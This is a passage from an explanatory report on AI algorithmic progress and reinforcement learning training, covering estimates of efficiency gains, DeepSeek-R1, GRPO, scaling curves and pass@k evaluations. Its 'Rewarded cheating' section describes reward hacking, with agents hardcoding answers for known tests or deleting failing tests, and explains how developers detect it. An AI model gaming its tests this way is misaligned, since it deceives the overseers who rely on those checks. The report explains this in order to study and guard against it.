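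This has the same form as the formula for compute-equivalent gain, so it is just as sensitive to the slope. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for Ho and colleagues to estimate k. The slope from Llama 2 gives a rate of about 4× per year, and the flatter slope from Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. They don't know why it is flatter. Their full range is 1× to 50× per year.

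The estimate partly includes post-training. The scores come from finished models, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, so they reflect whatever post-training added. The compute figures mostly cover pretraining, because developers publish little about how much compute they use afterwards.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes two meanings of "algorithmic progress". Progress at the frontier is how much faster the most capable models improve because of better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls.

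The rate of catch-up progress is more relevant to a rival, and it is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them at the time. Catch-up may also be faster than frontier progress, since a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of a model that has already reached it.

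MIRI chooses a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of catch-up at that score. Across scores, for models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate was a factor of 16 per year and a weighted average was about 60.

The estimates vary widely by score. The compute needed to score 20 fell by a factor of about 9 per year, while the compute needed to score 45 apparently fell by a factor of 30,000 per year. The trend line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, by MIRI's estimate, but a week is too short for methods to have improved tenfold. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest version of Llama 3.1 lowers the weighted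 average from 57 to 44 but doesn't change the median, so the median of 16 is the safer figure. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high estimate of how fast methods improve. The full version of MIRI's analysis reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute on the same questions, which offsets part of the saving in training. MIRI's scores include the benefits of post-training and long reasoning, but its compute figures leave out both. MIRI assumes that post-training usually adds less than 10% to pretraining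 compute, which is a less safe assumption for recent models with long reinforcement learning runs.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Excluded |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, distilled ones excluded | 6 times (1 to 50) | Included in scores, mostly missing from compute |
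| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | Included in scores, missing from compute |
| Epoch AI's 2026 essay | Author's judgement of the evidence | 10 times (2 to 50) | Included in both |

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from these differences in coverage. A rate that includes reasoning training should be higher than one that covers only pretraining, and reaching an old level should be easier than setting a new one. The newer estimates also rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

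Some sources still cite lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares the 2024 estimate with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times per year and an estimate of 3 from *The Price of Progress*. Their agreement provides limited support, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, while the 2024 estimate covers pretraining. For training as a whole, the evidence supports little more precision than "several times per year". A rate of 3 is probably too low for catch-up with today's methods.

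### Gains that depend on scale

An improvement of 10 times per year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved that much, because the two models' designs are not that different. It suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain. Another part may come from a few old inventions that become more valuable as developers use more compute.

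In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) rather than a single number, where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A small experiment shows what a large developer would gain if f is the same at every scale, but understates the large developer's gain if f rises with C.

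Researchers trained small language models using two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's leading models. Most of the later refinements to the Transformer each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and that saving barely changed with scale. The Transformer's own advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to typical training budgets in 2023 gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of the total comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

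The baseline also affects the apparent rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same modern design with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% per year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress against the Transformer is zero. Years of rapid progress relative to an old design therefore don't guarantee any improvement on current ones.

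*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached a different conclusion. It allowed for methods that change how steeply performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible. But it used historical models, and newer methods and larger compute budgets arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could change one thing at a time, but their largest model had 29 million weights, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's 32 billion. Epoch AI notes that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their result conclusive, which seems too strong for such a long extrapolation, although the widening gap within the experiment is real evidence.

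The same paper illustrates scale-dependence with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with A = 10 and T = 10 has a capability of 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well increases capability to 10,000. Under this model, a rival who learned every secret of a leading laboratory but had a tenth of its compute would get only part of the benefit.

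Real rivals are probably less constrained than this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware. But one H800 chip can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about ten seconds, and no serious competitor trains at that scale. Their experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, scaffolding and better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. With less compute, they might have found other methods.

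The gains from some post-training techniques also depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues report that worked examples in the prompt do little for small models, that chain of thought usually helps large models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A gain measured on one model may therefore differ on a larger one.

### Combining techniques, and what testers should allow for

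Multiplying the lower bounds for the five techniques in the survey table gives a combined gain of about 3 million-fold. This total isn't credible, partly because the figures come from different tasks and partly because the techniques overlap. For example, a verifier has fewer errors to catch when the model already reasons carefully.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the gains from changes to architecture and pretraining overlap. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined gave a factor of only 7.9. DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early programming model, is a similar example from after pretraining. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved by a version with a billion weights rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the six together gave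 a gain of about a factor of 6, an average of 1.35 per technique. They expect diminishing returns in general but found too few studies to measure them.

This matters for the safety margin that METR wanted to estimate with its GPT-4 experiments. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best available techniques and that developers add such a margin by taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy added a margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treating the warning threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

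Rearranging the formula for compute-equivalent gain gives an estimate of how large a buffer should be. On a test where scores rise s points per tenfold increase in compute, later techniques with a combined gain of G would add s × log₁₀(G) points. With s = 10, two later techniques worth a factor of 5 each would add 14 points if their gains multiplied. They would add about 9 if they overlapped as much as the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so assuming that gains multiply is more cautious.

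Even that may not be cautious enough, because an average gain is a poor guide to the effect of a technique built for one dangerous task. Connecting a model to laboratory equipment may barely change its general scores but greatly increase what it can do in chemistry. Eli and Joel therefore recommend measuring performance directly on tests related to dangerous abilities, rather than relying on compute-equivalent gain.

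The right buffer also depends on who controls the model. A developer that keeps the weights can watch how customers use the model, test it again when a new technique appears, and restrict access if necessary. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can no longer do any of this, and the original buffer has to cover every improvement that anyone later finds.

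## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both teach a model to imitate existing text. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model using scores on its own attempts. The source of those scores strongly affects what the model can learn.

### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

InstructGPT's developers had raters compare answers to the same prompt, then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The reward model can score any number of new answers without a person reading each one.

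Preference training works well for qualities that people can recognise but no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply addresses the question. It is much less effective at teaching a model to answer difficult questions correctly. A rater who can't tell a valid proof from a plausible one will sometimes prefer the plausible one, and the reward model will learn the same mistake.

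The preferences can also come from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The company trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, because the order can bias the judgment.

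With a verifiable reward, a program scores the model's attempts instead of a judge. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The check takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so developers can run it over millions of attempts.

However, this works only for tasks with checkable results. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training problems because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. The program also checks only the final answer. Their training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a correct guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning.

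### One training step

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many other developers now use in some form. Each step begins with the model writing several answers to the same question. A grader scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The result of this comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

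Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

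Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore becomes more likely, and sensible opening steps in a wrong answer become less likely. Over many groups these errors should partly cancel, since sensible steps appear more often in correct answers.

The algorithm also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token it calculates

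ρ = probability under the current weights / probability when the model wrote the answer

and multiplies the advantage by ρ. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.24, ρ is 1.2. A typical rule stops rewarding further increases once ρ passes about 1.2 or 1.3. The limit matters because developers reuse the answers for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the weights had already changed 15 times since the model wrote the answers. GRPO can also subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty small and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change a great deal over the whole run.

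An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra model instead of using a group of answers. The extra model is usually about as large as the main one and predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is difficult when the main model may later correct a mistake and start again. In DeepSeek's test on competition maths, PPO with its default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning. GRPO's main advantage therefore seems to be that it needs less computing power and is easier to run.

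### Why the base model matters

If none of the 8 answers is correct, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the weights don't change. The same happens if all 8 are correct. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

The starting model's success rate is very important. If that rate is p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

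| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct answer in a group of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the developer has to run about 63 groups of 16, or 1,000 attempts, to get one group the model can learn from. A rare success has a large effect, since a single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87. But at a success rate of 1 in a million, the model would almost never produce a correct answer, however good the algorithm.

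Questions also stop being useful as the model improves. At a success rate of 99%, all 16 answers in a group are correct 85% of the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that permanently dropping a question once the model gets it right at least 90% of the time improved the final result. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

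*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* addresses a shortage of correct answers by using a model that has already had reinforcement learning to help train another from the same base. The new model writes 15 of the 16 answers in each group alone. In the other, the trained model replaces individual tokens where it strongly disagrees with the new model's choice. The researchers report faster learning and higher scores than in an ordinary run. The method needs the trained model's probability for each token, which usually means having its weights.

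### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published both models in January 2025, and the paper later appeared in *Nature*. Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning. Its prompt was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning and then the answer, each between markers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

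On AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model the company built on the same base model, scored 39.2%.

These AIME problems were public before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so the data may include some of them. Guo and colleagues removed text that overlapped with test questions, but they acknowledge that their filter can't remove paraphrases. A better check is CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gain.

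R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward was not based on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

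The most likely explanation is that attempts with more checking were correct more often and so had higher advantages. Raising the length limit may also have contributed. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped, which suggests that some attempts had been reaching the old limit. The training algorithm may have contributed too, because a common version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer is penalized less when the answer is long.

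Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in its training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. It is therefore misleading to say that R1-Zero learned to reason from nothing. Without that material, the base model might have started well below 15.6%, with fewer correct answers to learn from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. The last column shows AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

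| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | SWE-bench Verified | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Base model plus reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 1444 | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Base model plus a few thousand worked examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 74.0% | 1687 | 44.6% | 55.8% |
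| R1-Dev3 | Base model plus 800,000 worked examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 45.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning with verifiable and preference rewards | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% | 87.6% |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, verifiable rewards added 15 points on AIME and about 6 on AlpacaEval. The last stage, which included preference rewards, added about 25 points on AlpacaEval but fewer than 2 on AIME. These results fit the idea that each kind of reward mostly improves what it measures, although the programming rating also rose a good deal in the last stage.

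Dev1 and Dev3 are more surprising because neither had any reinforcement learning of its own. They learned by imitating reasoning that R1-Zero and Dev2 had written, and Dev3 did as well on AIME as R1-Zero. This way of working through problems emerged through reinforcement learning, but the base model could then learn it from examples. This helps anyone who can obtain such examples, and DeepSeek itself used them to train much smaller models.

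The training cost little by industry standards. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips. The additional data and training for R1 brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This total excludes pretraining, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and salaries.

### Effects on other skills and inside the model

Training on one subject doesn't reliably help with others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but still didn't improve across subjects in general.

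What happens inside the model is less clear. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier in the text. In a maths model with 1.5 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought in fewer, and heads came into and fell out of use as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of mechanisms the model already has.

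Their evidence that particular heads cause the improvement is weaker. Switching off the supposed reasoning heads in a small model that had learned from R1's outputs lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%. In a larger model of the same kind, switching them off raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so some of these changes may be noise.

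### From questions to agent tasks

A maths question needs only a prompt and a reference answer, but an agent task needs an RL environment, the software world in which the model acts during training. For the equation bug, the environment would contain a copy of the repository from before the repair, the bug report, and tools for searching, editing and running code. It would also set a limit on time or steps. When the agent submits its repair, a grader runs tests to check that the bug is gone and the rest of the library still works. The environment then resets so that the next attempt starts from the same state.

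GRPO works as before, except that each member of the group is a whole session of commands and results rather than one written answer. Every command in a successful session, useful or useless, gets the same advantage.

DeepSeek had only begun to do this. Its training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem came with a bug report, the faulty code and a set of failing tests. But running the tests took so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on these problems. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only 7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, whereas it gained over 40 points on AIME. R1 also couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Developers have since gone much further. Cursor, for example, ran reinforcement learning inside the scaffold that its customers use.

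Agent attempts take a lot of compute. At Claude Opus 4.8's average of 367,000 tokens per SWE-bench task, a group of 16 attempts would use 5.9 million tokens and yield only 16 pass-or-fail results. Attempts also finish at very different times, which leaves chips idle. Khatri and colleagues reduce this idle time by having some chips generate answers continuously while others update the weights. The generating chips receive new weights even in the middle of an answer. In their maths experiments, this reached about the same final accuracy as the usual arrangement with much less compute.

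Building a good grader also takes work. DeepSeek collected thousands of programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it had a model write programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek threw out the tests that correct solutions failed, then kept those that known wrong solutions failed. This was possible because contest sites hold many correct and incorrect solutions. A company that wants to train a model on accounting or laboratory work usually has no such collection.

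Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that the growth of reinforcement learning will probably be limited by how fast developers can build environments. A rival may well find the environments harder to obtain than the algorithm. DeepSeek published the formulas and most of the settings for the GRPO algorithm, but leading developers normally keep their environments in-house.

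### Rewarded cheating

A grader only approximates what the developer wants. If an attempt can score well without doing the task properly, training will make that kind of attempt more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose the tests for the equation bug try only three equations. An agent could write code that recognises those three and returns stored answers. If it had permission to edit the tests, it could delete the ones that fail. GRPO can't distinguish such a trick from a real repair. If one attempt in 16 uses the trick and the other 15 fail, the trick gets an advantage of +3.87, just as a real repair would if it were the only success, and the model uses the trick more often. Once all 16 attempts pass by cheating, every advantage is 0 and nothing pushes the model back towards real repairs.

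Reward models are especially easy to exploit because they learn only a rough approximation of quality from a limited set of examples. When Guo and colleagues trained against their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. They used no reward model for R1-Zero.

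Fixed tests are harder to fool, but they catch only the errors they check for. DeepSeek hid the test cases for its contest problems from the model so that it couldn't copy the expected results. Developers also need a separate measure of success. DeepSeek noticed the problem with its reward model because it was tracking contest performance as well as the reward. Scoring new problems with the same grader would not have been enough, since a trick that fools the grader in training will probably fool it on new problems too.

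### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves as reinforcement learning continues. They describe it with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

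For example, a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58% after 8,000. Another 8,000 GPU-hours adds about 1 point.

The researchers tested the formula on a model with 8 billion weights. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A developer can therefore compare methods in short runs and pay for a long run only with the best one. Short runs without a fitted curve can mislead, because some methods that improve quickly at first stop improving at a lower level of performance.

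Small technical choices can move that ceiling. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts ρ. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. The change made little difference to the same model once the other improvements were in place, so there seems to be more than one way to get a stable run. A rival could not learn a detail like this from a model's outputs, but it could read about this one because another developer had already published the fix.

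Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results. A larger model helped more. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, calls model size the most effective option that Khatri and colleagues tried. Better pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore support each other, and a developer can't fully replace one with the other.

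The ceiling applies to a given model and set of problems. The main experiments trained repeatedly on about 53,000 maths problems, so performance may have levelled off partly because the model ran out of new things to learn from them.

Results from 2026 suggest that the shape of the curve varies. Cheng and colleagues compared the curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Over the next 150 steps, the Qwen model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions for maths held up well to about twice the original compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains in line with the simpler rule for its Muse Spark model, although Meta measured them on training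 scores. Nobody has shown that a curve from a small maths run can predict how well a leading model will do at agent tasks.

### The argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a more pessimistic case. From published results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he concludes that an improvement that takes 100 times more inference compute would typically take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. In the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, he extends this to a whole generation of GPT models. Each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, which other estimates equate to roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude, matching the gain from one generation would take a 1,000,000-fold increase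 in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord thinks the first reasoning models made large gains only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Multiplying a tiny amount by 10 is easy, but doing so repeatedly soon becomes impractical.

He explains this in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by comparing how much information the model gets from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit of information. If it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits per attempt, because failure was almost certain anyway.

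This explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but only partly explains why its returns diminish so fast. If it were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, every level of performance would take 10,000 times more compute, but each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. Returns would fall faster only if the information gained per unit of compute shrank during training. This happens when answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did, but that probably accounts for only part of the effect Ord found. Information also varies in value, and a single bit showing that a method of solving equations works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of web pages.

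Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already do with enough inference compute, adding more of it is often cheaper than further reinforcement learning. But it points out that Ord had little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the methods have probably become more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would have allowed, so an exchange rate between the two is meaningless for those tasks. Ord's exact figures are therefore doubtful, but his broader point that each further gain requires much more compute agrees with the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured.

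### The share of compute

According to Epoch AI, most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all post-training, including reinforcement learning. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

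The best-known sign of the shift is GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less total compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It estimates that the new reasoning methods allowed about a tenfold cut in pretraining for the same performance. For example, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

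The highest estimate comes from The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times. It says American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. "Computing resources" could include experiments and failed runs, and "related" techniques could include generating training data, so the figure isn't comparable with R1-Zero's 3.75%.

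A large increase is still plausible. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from R1-Zero's share, it would match pretraining compute in about six months if pretraining compute stayed constant. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, because once reinforcement learning takes a large part of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

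## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is there

Developers put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, so it matters what they get for it. One position is that the training makes existing solutions more likely. For example, the trained model might solve on its first attempt a problem that the base model solved once in fifty. This is the strong reading of unhobbling, applied to reinforcement learning. The other position is that the training makes new solutions reachable, so that the model solves problems the base model would have failed in any realistic number of attempts.

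A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every answer has some chance of appearing even before reinforcement learning. The second position therefore can't mean that training makes impossible answers possible. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem accessible if a single attempt has more than a small chance ε of solving it. On the first position, reinforcement learning raises success rates on problems that were already above this threshold, while on the second it also lifts many problems over it.

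### Pass@k

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

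Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it always solves A and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model's success rate is 25 times the base model's. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better, because its chance of solving each problem at least once has passed the trained model's 50%. Training can therefore make a model much more reliable while reducing the set of problems it can solve.

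### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using six benchmarks and values of k up to 128 or 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as k grew and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and visual maths, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

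They also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

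The losses at k = 256 are small compared with the gains at k = 1. Most of the loss on new problems came late in training. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was overfitting. With 128 problems per step, it had seen each training problem about 29 times by the end. The late narrowing may be due more to training too long on a small set than to reinforcement learning in general.

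The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning. They took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and these answers had perplexity as low as the base model's own most typical answers.

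This is weak evidence. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it hides a few unlikely choices in a long answer. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If five of those tokens had a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity would rise only to 1.14, but the whole answer would be about 6 billion times less likely. The perplexity would change just as little if those five tokens contained the decisive idea.

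Distillation had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base model at every k. A likely reason is that the teacher's outputs include solutions the student would rarely generate itself, whereas GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model already generates.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an attempt as correct if the final answer is right. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would score about 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. A base model doesn't guess at random, but over a thousand attempts some bad reasoning will end at the right number.

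In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO, at up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model also soon found correctly reasoned solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

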